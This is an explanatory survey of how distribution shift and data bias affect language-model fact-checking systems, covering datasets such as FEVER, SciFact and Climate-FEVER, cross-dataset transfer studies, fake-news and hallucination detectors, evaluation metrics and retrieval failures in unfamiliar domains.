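# Distribution shift and data bias in language-model fact-checking

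## How a language model checks a claim, and what can change after testing

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Most current systems rely on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. A verifier uses such a model to give a verdict on a claim, either from what the model learned in training or after it reads documents retrieved for the purpose. The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Researchers first proposed verifiers as aids for journalists and moderators, but millions of users now rely on chatbots to check claims, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

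Developers test a verifier on claims that human annotators have labelled, and the score measures its performance on those claims. Distribution shift is a difference between the claims, evidence or labels used in training or testing and those that come later. Data bias is a systematic slant in the material, such as a training set in which nearly every claim about vaccines is false, or a collection of sources that covers one country thoroughly and its neighbour hardly at all. Either can change a verdict even when the claim and the facts stay the same.

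### From claim to verdict

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its dataset of the same name with the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The dataset's source collection (the documents from which a verifier can retrieve evidence) consists of the opening sections of Wikipedia pages.

The baseline system first retrieves pages by scoring them with TF-IDF, a measure that counts the words a page shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. It keeps the few highest-scoring pages and ranks their sentences in a similar way. The relevant sentences here are one from the page about the riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and one from the county's page, which calls it the most populous in the country.

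A second model then takes the claim and the selected sentences and classifies whether the sentences imply the claim, contradict it or leave it open. Researchers call this task textual entailment or natural language inference. If the model receives both sentences, the verdict should be "supported". If it receives only the sentence about the riots, the verdict should be "not enough information", even though the claim is true and Wikipedia contains the proof. A wrong final verdict can therefore come from an error in either finding the evidence or comparing it with the claim.

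A claim does not always contain the words needed to find the text that settles it. Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim never mentions Hawaii. Newer systems therefore add dense retrieval, which converts the claim and the document into vectors of numbers and compares them, so a match does not depend on shared words. The baseline for climate claims in *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) combines word matching with dense retrieval. BM25, a word-matching formula that also corrects for document length, selects 1,500 scientific abstracts. A model that compares vectors reorders them, a slower model that processes the claim and each abstract together reorders the best 150, and the top five become the evidence.

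### Fine-tuned, prompted and searching verifiers

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of the task. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a verifier for scientific claims this way in *Fact or Fiction*. After TF-IDF retrieves some abstracts, one fine-tuned model selects the sentences that bear on the claim and another assigns the label. Such a system learns what "refuted" means from the annotators' labels, not from a written definition, and it also picks up any other pattern in their examples, whether or not that pattern has to do with truth.

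A prompted model has not been trained on labelled claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tests Meta's Llama 3.1 models with a prompt that describes each label, supplies the claim and the evidence, and asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Researchers call this prompting "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no solved examples and "few-shot" if it contains some. They can also leave out the evidence, so that the model has only its memory to work from.

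A model with web search writes its own queries. In *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the model drafts a plan, issues a query, reads the results, reasons about them, and then either searches again or answers, with a limit of three searches. That model searches a corpus chosen in advance. A commercial chatbot searches the live web, where results may differ from one week to the next, so tests of it are hard to repeat. One remedy is to freeze the evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim that accompanies AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers investigated.

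These designs overlap. Veri-R1 runs its own searches and also learns from labelled claims, and a fine-tuned reader can use results from any search engine.

### Where training and sources enter

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights to predict that text better. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can later recall without reading any evidence (the weights are also called parameters). This knowledge ends at the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the pre-training data. It can also contain errors from the training text, which often includes inaccurate or misleading content, according to *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025).

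Post-training covers the stages after that, such as fine-tuning on example chats and on people's preferences between answers. It can also target fact-checking directly. Veri-R1, by He and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A correct label earns up to two points, a correct selection of evidence up to one, and a properly formatted answer one. For claims whose true label is "supported" or "refuted", a correct label earns both points only if the model found all the gold evidence, meaning the evidence annotators marked as settling the claim. Finding more than half earns one point, and anything less earns none. A correct "not enough information" earns both points without any evidence. Changing these point values would probably change how readily the model commits to "supported" or "refuted".

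The source collection affects the result when the model checks a claim. If the collection lacks the document that settles the claim, better reading can't make up for the gap, and if it contains unreliable documents, the model may retrieve them as evidence. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) let annotators for *AVeriTeC* search the whole web and flagged results from sites known for misinformation. They allowed annotators to use flagged results because showing that a claim comes from an untrustworthy site is a legitimate way to check it. In the finished dataset, 85 answers are based on a flagged source.

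A model that reads a passage computes its verdict from both the passage and its weights, which store what it learned in training, so a correct verdict alone does not show that the passage affected it.

### The recurring datasets

A few datasets supply most of the evidence about how verifiers behave, and their claims come from different sources. FEVER's annotators wrote claims by restating facts from Wikipedia and then altering them, for example by negating a statement or swapping one entity for another. The claims in SciFact (Wadden and colleagues) started as sentences in which one scientific paper describes the findings of another. Experts rewrote these as single statements and negated some to obtain claims that the literature refutes. For *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues gathered equal numbers of climate claims from scientifically informed and sceptical websites.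 The organisers of ClimateCheck took climate claims from existing resources and rephrased them in the style of tweets (*NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing*, 2025).

Two further sets draw on PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation that rates statements on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced one of them, LIAR, and trained classifiers on each statement's wording and details about its speaker, without retrieved evidence. DeVerna and colleagues collected the other, which covers the PolitiFact archive from 2007 to October 2024.

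| Dataset | Claims | Evidence | Labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445, written from Wikipedia | Opening sections of Wikipedia pages | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Thorne and colleagues |
| AVeriTeC | 4,568, from 50 fact-checking organisations | Web pages, condensed into questions and answers | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | Schlichtkrull and colleagues |
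| SciFact | 1,409, from scientific papers | 5,183 abstracts | Supports, refutes, no information | Wadden and colleagues |
| Climate-FEVER | 1,535, from websites | Five Wikipedia sentences per claim | Supports, refutes, disputed, not enough information | Diggelmann and colleagues |
| ClimateCheck (2026) | 958, in social-media style | Abstracts from a corpus of 394,269 publications | Supports, refutes, not enough information | Abu Ahmad and colleagues |
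| LIAR | 12,836, from PolitiFact | None in the original tests | Six PolitiFact ratings | Wang |
| PolitiFact archive | 24,611 | None, web search or summaries of PolitiFact articles, depending on the test | Six PolitiFact ratings | DeVerna and colleagues |

Fact-checking datasets differ in what they label. In FEVER and AVeriTeC each label applies to a claim, while in SciFact and ClimateCheck it applies to a claim paired with one abstract because, as Wadden and colleagues explain, an overall verdict on a scientific claim would require a systematic review by a team of experts. Climate-FEVER has labels at both levels. Annotators judged each of a claim's five evidence sentences separately, and a rule then combined the judgments. A claim is labeled "not enough information" if no sentence supports or refutes it, and "disputed" if some sentences support it and others refute it. The choice of what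 to label also affects how claims are counted. Usmanova and colleagues list 7,675 claims for Climate-FEVER, which matches its 1,535 claims multiplied by five sentences each.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for what the verifier reads, the claim plus any evidence, and y for the correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) records how often each combination of input and label occurs, and it factors in two ways:

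P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shift in language processing, classifies shifts by which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays fixed. The inputs look different, but the rule that connects them to labels is the same. Diggelmann and colleagues illustrate such a difference in inputs with two claims about the climate. A typical FEVER claim reads "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming." One they found on the web accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of misleading humanity about climate change and sea levels, and adds that a cooling period driven by the sun is not far off. A verifier trained only on claims like the first would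 have to handle an accusation, a prediction and a causal theory in one sentence. Because x includes the evidence, switching from encyclopedia sentences to scientific abstracts also changes P(x), even if the style of the claims stays the same.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. True and false claims each look the same as before, but their proportions differ. Most claims in AVeriTeC are "refuted" (57% in the training set and 62% in the test set), which Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute to journalists' tendency to pick false or misleading claims to work on. People who ask a chatbot about something they have just read may well send it a different mix. FEVER has a built-in label shift because 55% of its training claims are "supported", while its development and test sets contain the three labels in equal numbers.

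The proportions matter because a good guess depends on them. Suppose that a certain kind of input is twice as common among false claims as among true ones. In a pool where 60% of claims are false, the odds that such a claim is false are 1.5 × 2, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. In a pool where 20% are false, the odds are 0.25 × 2, or 1 to 2, and the probability drops to 33%. The best guess flips from "false" to "true" although nothing about the claim has changed. (P(y | x) has moved here too, but only as a consequence of the new proportions. The labels still mean what they meant.)

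Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays fixed, so the same claim with the same evidence should now get a different label. In fact-checking, this happens most easily between "refuted" and "not enough information". FEVER and AVeriTeC both discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". FEVER had evidence that she is a Colombian singer and advised annotators to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not use their own knowledge of the world. The AVeriTeC guidelines allow "refuted", because so much information exists about her that a link to Canada would have surfaced. Their evidence is somewhat fuller (born in Colombia, Colombian citizenship, home in Spain), but it doesn't rule out Canadian citizenship either.

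According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted merely because no supporting evidence exists. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, annotators must override that practice. A verifier that has learned one convention will make mistakes under another, even if it interprets every document correctly. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this kind of change, known as concept shift, the hardest type of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and the system needs fresh information, such as new labelled examples, to adapt. A prompted verifier can at least be given the new rule in its instructions.

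A new setting usually differs from the old one in more than one way. Compared with FEVER, Climate-FEVER has a narrower topic, longer sentences, different proportions of labels and an additional "disputed" category. If a verifier scores lower on Climate-FEVER than on FEVER, the scores alone are not enough to tell which of these differences caused the drop.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct label. It can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. If 80 of 100 claims are false and 20 are true, a verifier that answers "false" every time is 80% accurate without checking any of them.

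Macro-F1 exposes the trick by scoring each label separately. Precision, for a given label, is the share of claims given that label which deserved it. Recall is the share of claims deserving the label which received it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the label "false", the verifier has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.00, so its F1 is 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89. It finds none of the 20 "true" claims, so its F1 for that label is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, (0.89 + 0) / 2 = 0.44. Some researchers instead report a weighted F1, which weights each label by its frequency and would give this verifier 0.71, so a reader needs to know which average a paper uses.

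Label shift can lower both accuracy and macro-F1. If only 30 of the next 100 claims are false, the same verifier's accuracy falls to 30% and its macro-F1 to 0.23, even though the verifier itself has not changed.

Several benchmarks also score systems on the evidence they find. Thorne and colleagues count a "supported" or "refuted" verdict as correct only if the system also provides the right evidence sentences. Abu Ahmad and colleagues rank ClimateCheck systems by adding the weighted F1 of their labels to recall at five, the share of a claim's relevant abstracts that appear in the system's top five results. The maximum score is therefore 2.

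## Verifiers trained on one set of claims and tested on another

If the false claims in a training set tend to contain certain words, a fine-tuned verifier can score well by spotting those words and largely ignoring the evidence. Test claims from the same dataset won't expose this, because the same words predict which of them are false. The weakness shows up when the verifier is tested on claims that someone else wrote or collected.

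### Claims that give away their labels

In the best-known early case, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on FEVER's claims without any evidence. Their paper, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, reports that the model reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label. This was only 8 points below a leading system that used the evidence.

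To find the words responsible, they ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is the phrase and l the label. The first factor favours phrases that often occur with the label, and the second favours phrases that occur with it more often than chance would predict. Most of the top phrases for "refuted" were negations. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of "yet to" were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all claims were refuted. This happened because annotators often wrote refuted claims by negating true sentences.

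BERT might also have recalled facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its pre-training data. Results from an older model suggest that this mattered less. Given only the claims, that model scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large body of text, and still scored 54.1% with random vectors, which contain no world knowledge.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test that a verifier cannot pass using the claim's wording alone. They took a FEVER pair, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence confirming it, and wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Swapping the evidence between the pairs gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a verifier that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the pairs right. The symmetric test set has 956 pairs.

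Three classifiers trained on FEVER did badly on the new pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims to 58.3%, and the other two fell from 81.8% to 58.7% and from 80.8% to 55.9%. Some of the new evidence is false in the real world, so a verifier that relies on memorized facts instead of the evidence would also fail. The test can therefore show that a verifier neglects the evidence, but not whether it relies on the claim's wording or on memorized facts.

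They gave extra weight in training to claims in which a give-away phrase carries an unexpected label. BERT's accuracy rose to 61.6% on the new pairs and dropped to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER claims. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) did better with a method called product of experts, which multiplies the main model's label probabilities by those of a claim-only model during training. Claims whose wording alone predicts the label then contribute little to what the main model learns. This added 9.8 points on the symmetric test. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a version that replaces the claim-only model with a small, weak one, so that nobody has to specify the bias in advance, raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered accuracy on FEVER by 3.6 points. Even the best of these results, about 66%, is far below the 84% that the same model scored on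 FEVER.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two datasets of real-life claims built from fact-checkers' archives, a model trained only on claims beat one that also received a second text. The second text in those datasets doesn't work as evidence, so the model had little to gain from it. On FEVER, adding the evidence raised accuracy from 61.5% to 88.9%.

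A more direct approach was to change the training data so that a verifier has to use the evidence. Schuster and colleagues had pointed to the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won in July 2019. A verifier reading her updated Wikipedia page should then have reversed its verdict. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset built from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact. Each claim comes with two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports it. A verifier that ignores the passages gives the same verdict both times, so it can't get both right.

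### Transfer between eleven datasets

A verifier that uses its evidence may still fail on a new subject. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) ran the first broad study of this problem, *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*. They converted eight sources into a common format of claim, evidence and label. Three sources also have a version with longer evidence, which makes eleven datasets from six domains: Wikipedia, climate, science, health, an online forum and questions from search users. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a general model with 355 million parameters, on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others.

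The table gives macro-F1 for the five datasets that have all three labels and sentence-length evidence. Scores in bold are for verifiers trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Trained on (number of claims) | FEVER | VitaminC | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (145,327) | **0.89** | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| VitaminC (370,653) | 0.65 | **0.87** | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
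| Climate-FEVER (6,140) | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.63** | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SciFact (868) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | **0.54** | 0.04 |
| PubHealth (8,370) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.42 | **0.72** |

Pan and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 20.8% when verifiers were trained on the best alternative dataset instead of the target dataset. The drop varies widely between datasets. On PubHealth, a set of health claims from fact-checking sites and news, the best verifier trained on another dataset scores 0.22, compared with 0.72 for one trained on PubHealth. On SciFact, a verifier trained on FEVER slightly outperforms one trained on SciFact's own 868 claims.

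Training on contrastive evidence, as in VitaminC, does not help much with transfer to climate and scientific claims. VitaminC has two and a half times as many training claims as FEVER, yet models trained on FEVER transfer better to both kinds of claim. Learning to respond to a changed number or name in a Wikipedia sentence is evidently different from learning to interpret a scientific abstract.

Pan and colleagues were surprised that verifiers trained on FEVER did well on SciFact, since critics had dismissed FEVER's artificial claims as unrepresentative. Compared with training on the target dataset, scores fell by 36.9% on average from artificial claims to natural ones, by 56% between natural datasets, and by 72% from natural claims to artificial ones. To test whether training-set size explained these differences, Pan and colleagues cut every training set to 800 claims. Scores for verifiers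 trained on FEVER then fell to 0.14 on Climate-FEVER, 0.20 on SciFact and 0.25 on PubHealth, and verifiers trained on natural claims transferred slightly better than those trained on artificial ones.

Those three scores are almost exactly what a verifier would get by answering "supported" every time. Given the label proportions that Pan and colleagues list, that strategy would score 0.13, 0.20 and 0.25. The model had probably not learned the task from 800 FEVER claims, so the experiment confirms that training-set size matters but provides little evidence about whether natural claims make better training material. The same doubt applies to the poor transfer from SciFact, whose full training set is hardly larger.

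The effect of evidence length was clearer, because FEVER exists in two versions with the same claims and labels. One supplies the relevant sentences, which average about 36 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other supplies the surrounding paragraph, which averages about 369. On SciFact's evidence sentences, the verifier trained on short evidence scored 0.56 and the one trained on paragraphs scored 0.28. The verifier trained on short evidence did better even on whole abstracts, scoring 0.45 against 0.22. A model trained on long passages has to work out which sentence matters as well as what it implies. Pan and colleagues conclude that precise evidence makes it easier to learn to judge what the evidence implies.

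Much of the loss comes from confusion between "refuted" and "not enough information", where dataset conventions differ most. "Refuted" was the hardest label on almost every dataset. When Pan and colleagues removed the "not enough information" claims, leaving two labels, the verifier trained on FEVER scored 0.87 on SciFact and 0.80 on Climate-FEVER. Guessing is easier with two labels, but that alone wouldn't explain the rise from 0.56 to 0.87 on SciFact. Such a verifier can often tell support from contradiction in an unfamiliar subject, but is much worse at judging when the evidence is insufficient.

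### Fake-news detectors

Two larger studies of transfer concern fake-news detection, in which a model classifies an article or post as real or fake, or as reliable or unreliable. This task is looser than checking a claim against evidence. The model has no document to compare the text with, so a fine-tuned classifier relies heavily on style and subject. The label may also describe the publisher instead of any particular statement.

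Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, tested 12 methods on 10 English datasets. The methods ranged from word-count classifiers to prompted language models, and the datasets from celebrity gossip to posts about COVID-19. In one experiment they trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the nine others. The older methods had a median F1 of around 0.50, close to guessing. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned model that was the strongest when training and test data matched, did little better in most pairings. After training on ISOT, a large collection of news articles, it scored 1.00 on ISOT but averaged less than 0.50 on the other datasets. Near-perfect accuracy on a dataset like ISOT suggests that something other than truth separates the two classes.

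Their other experiments varied the training mixture. In one, each model was trained on 200 items from each of the ten datasets and tested on the remaining items. In another, each model was trained on all the items in nine datasets and tested on the tenth. The F1 scores below are averages of the published scores across the ten datasets.

| Model | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on 200 items from each of ten | Trained on the nine other datasets |
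|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID, designed for new domains | Not tested | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted without examples | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The prompted model had no training on the task, so its row changes only with the choice of test items. (The paper's nine-dataset results for BERT and for logistic regression, a simple word-count method, are identical in all ten columns. At least one of the two is probably a copying error, and the table leaves both out.)

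For DeBERTa, 200 items from the target dataset helped more than tens of thousands from elsewhere. This is useful for anyone who can label 200 items, but it also suggests that the model quickly learns each dataset's quirks. MERMAID contains several component networks and a gate that selects which of them handles a text. When trained on only 200 items per dataset, the gate sent nearly every text to the same component. It worked better when trained on nine full datasets, and MERMAID then beat the other trained models on six of the ten unseen datasets.

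Dell'Oglio and colleagues caution that their design cannot isolate a cause, because each dataset differs from the others in topic, period, genre and labelling rules at once (two count satire as real news, for example). They conclude that models transfer better within a genre than between genres, but their averages support this only in part. DeBERTa trained on articles about celebrities scored 0.68 on other article datasets and 0.55 on the rest, but when trained on COVID-19 posts it scored slightly higher on articles than on other short or mixed texts.

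Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, come closer to separating the causes. They collected 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022, and labelled each article with the rating that the website Media Bias/Fact Check gave its publisher. They then held back one category of article at a time and fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa on the rest. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, even when the classes are unequal in size.

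| Held back from training | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, held-back articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| The publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| All years but one | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
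| "Questionable source" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

Models did no worse on a new event, even the pandemic, which brought much new vocabulary. Verhoeven and colleagues think this is because established publishers wrote about it much as they write about everything else. Most of the drop over time came from distant years, especially 2017, and models trained on any one year from 2020 to 2022 did about equally well on the other two. The large drops came from leaving a type of publisher out of training. Unreliable publishers in the collection lean right more often than left, so removing right-leaning publishers probably also removed many of the unreliable examples the model could learn from.

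The model performed better on unseen publishers when its training data came from a variety of publishers. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher for each rating, the drop in performance on unseen publishers grew from 0.10 to about 0.50, although the training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. Many datasets take all their reliable news from one or two outlets, so a model trained on them is likely to learn to recognize those outlets rather than reliable news in general.

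The publisher labels only roughly indicate whether an article is true. In a sample of 157 articles from different kinds of publisher, the researchers judged only 30 likely or almost certain to be non-credible when read alone. The scores mostly measure how well a model recognises a publisher's reputation from a single article.

### Checking model-written text against a document

The same problems affect verifiers that check the output of other models. A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents sometimes adds statements the documents don't support, which is a form of hallucination. A small verifier can compare each statement with its document and label it supported or unsupported, at a fraction of the cost of a large model. This task is close to the step in fact-checking where a claim is judged against evidence that has already been found.

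Verifiers are usually compared with MiniCheck-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 14,000 existing entailment examples and 21,000 generated by a larger model. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that its balanced accuracy was 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, a pool of existing datasets for this task, but 50.0% on SciFact. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of supported and unsupported statements that a verifier labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

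Their own one-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% on the pool and 64.7% on SciFact after fine-tuning on 24,100 examples in which GPT-4o-mini explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. They credit the explanations, because a version trained on the verdicts alone scored 57.5% on the pool and 21.7% on SciFact. The drop on the pool supports their view. The drop on SciFact is harder to interpret, because a verifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%. A score so far below chance suggests a fault such as reversed labels or unusable answers. The version trained with explanations made different errors on SciFact than on the pool. Its most common mistake on SciFact was failing to confirm claims that the abstract supports.

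The training method can also create new shortcuts. When Rao and colleagues replaced the written explanations with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and proper formatting, the model increasingly answered "supported" when a claim reused the document's phrases.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa on HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT was asked to write, and reached an F1 of 0.915. On SciFact the same detector scored 0.517, exactly the F1 it would get by calling all 106 test claims hallucinated. The reported accuracy of 34.9% also fits that pattern. Even on HaluEval, some of the detector's performance didn't depend on checking answers against the source text, since it did almost as well on the question-answering portion without that text.

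Other detectors look for signs of hallucination in the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, instead of comparing texts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several and found that none did better than random guessing on unfamiliar datasets.

MiniCheck's weakness on SciFact seems to be specific to certain material rather than a general tendency to ignore documents. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested detectors on cases where the supplied text contradicts a model's memorized knowledge, and MiniCheck-7B outperformed a new detector that itself separated supported from unsupported answers very well. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that every method, including large prompted models, was weak on FaithBench, a set of model-written summaries chosen to be difficult.

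Labelling errors in the benchmarks make these comparisons less reliable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including SciFact, and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers, and OpenAI's o1, which had been just behind it, moved ahead by four points. They had used four large models to flag suspicious labels, which they then checked by hand. This procedure may favour similar models, though they left those four out of the ranking. MiniCheck lagged most on claims that require combining several facts.

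### How much the remedies gain

Labelling a few claims from the new domain is a sensible baseline for judging any remedy. Pan and colleagues took verifiers trained on FEVER and trained them further on 50 claims per label from the target dataset. Macro-F1 on SciFact rose from 0.56 to 0.76, compared with 0.54 from training only on the full SciFact dataset. It rose from 0.22 to 0.41 on PubHealth, but only from 0.49 to 0.52 on Climate-FEVER.

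Pre-training on biomedical papers should help a model with medical vocabulary. Pan and colleagues compared BERT with BioBERT, a version further pre-trained on biology papers, and found that BioBERT's scores were 21% higher on average for climate, science and health claims. But BioBERT did not always do better. When trained on FEVER's short evidence, it scored 0.38 on SciFact, while BERT scored 0.40. RoBERTa-large, a larger general model, scored 0.56 without specialist pre-training.

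Two later comparisons also disagree. Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned models on 484 SciFact examples. PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical text from the start, classified 76% of the 106 test claims correctly against 60% for DeBERTa, a difference of 17 claims. In *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025) used a larger DeBERTa already trained on textual entailment, which beat PubMedBERT on SciFact by 0.61 to 0.57. Plain BERT matched PubMedBERT on SciFact and trailed it by only 0.003 on a set of health questions. Their classifiers also received retrieved abstracts and an explanation from a large model, which may have supplied the biomedical knowledge that the general models lacked. Specialist pre-training seems most useful when the alternative is a small general model with little other help.

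A model can write training claims for a new domain from unlabelled documents, which are usually easy to obtain. Pan and colleagues trained a generator on FEVER to produce a supported, refuted or undecidable claim for a given passage, applied it to evidence from the target domain and trained a verifier on the generated claims. Scores were 24.9% higher on average than with training on FEVER, mostly because the PubHealth score rose from 0.22 to 0.70. On the other four test sets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.03. About 30% of the generated claims did not match their intended label. After further training on 150 real claims, the verifier first trained on generated data scored 0.59 on SciFact, compared with 0.76 for the one first trained on FEVER.

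Synthetic training data works better when it targets a known weakness. Seo and colleagues generated examples that require combining several facts. Training a small verifier on them significantly improved its performance on the two benchmarks that test this skill, without harming its results elsewhere.

**Training on several domains.** The fake-news results above show the limit of this approach. DeBERTa trained on nine datasets averaged 0.60 on the tenth, and a purpose-built architecture raised that to 0.63. For document checking, Rao and colleagues added 614 SciFact examples and 398 arithmetic claims to their training data. Accuracy on SciFact rose only from 64.7% to 66.4%, even though the added examples came from the same dataset. Accuracy on arithmetic claims rose more, from 52.2% to 61.0%. Neither addition reduced accuracy on the original pool.

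A large model that is only prompted has no task training data to overfit, and it often does better than trained models on unfamiliar datasets. In the fake-news comparison, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.73 on datasets that the trained models had not seen, 0.10 more than the best of those models. It scored lower than DeBERTa where DeBERTa had training data from the same source. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a prompted model often rivals detectors trained on labels on benchmarks of answers written from retrieved documents.

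Solved examples in the prompt help if they illustrate the right task. Seo and colleagues found that nine handwritten examples improved 11 of the 12 large models they tested, and o1 with these examples was the best verifier overall. The researchers suspect that examples convey borderline cases that are hard to cover in written instructions. In the fake-news study, the examples came from other datasets that defined "fake" differently, and on average they made no difference or slightly reduced performance.

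On the articles in *Yesterday's News*, a prompted Llama 3 8B reached an MCC of 0.25, below the fine-tuned model's 0.33 on unfamiliar years. Two newer reasoning models beat the fine-tuned model on a sample of 28,000 articles, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.46, DeepSeek's model 0.52 and the fine-tuned model 0.41. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often referred to publishers and people whose reliability the models had already learned about. An article that is new to a fine-tuned classifier may not be new to a large model trained on much of the web, so the large models' scores probably overstate how well they would judge news from sources absent from their training data.

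## Finding and reading evidence in an unfamiliar domain

The transfer tests gave most verifiers the evidence. In ordinary use, a verifier must first find it by comparing the claim with thousands of documents. This search can fail in an unfamiliar domain even if the verifier would have interpreted the right document correctly.

### When a claim and its evidence use different words

Usmanova and colleagues paraphrase one post from ClimateCheck as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". They report that it shares no words with the abstract that supports it. Suppose that this abstract describes accelerating mass loss from polar glaciers. A person can see the connection, but a word-matching retriever has nothing to work with. BM25 scores a document by adding up one term for each word w in the claim:

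score = Σ IDF(w) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants (1.5 and 0.75 in this study). IDF(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. If none of the claim's words occur in the document, every f is 0, so the score is 0.

An irrelevant abstract needs only one matching word to outrank the relevant one. If "ice" occurs in one abstract in twenty, its IDF is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), and an abstract of average length that contains the word once also scores about 3. Nearly 20,000 of the 394,269 abstracts in ClimateCheck's corpus would then outrank the relevant one. The best system in the 2026 competition, described in *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026* (Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy, 2026), passes BM25's top 5,000 abstracts to slower models for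 a closer comparison, so the abstract about glaciers would not reach them. In the example from Usmanova and colleagues, the retriever returned a document about sea-surface temperature, and the verifier answered "not enough information".

Dense retrieval can bridge the gap only if the retriever's training taught it that the two phrasings mean the same thing.

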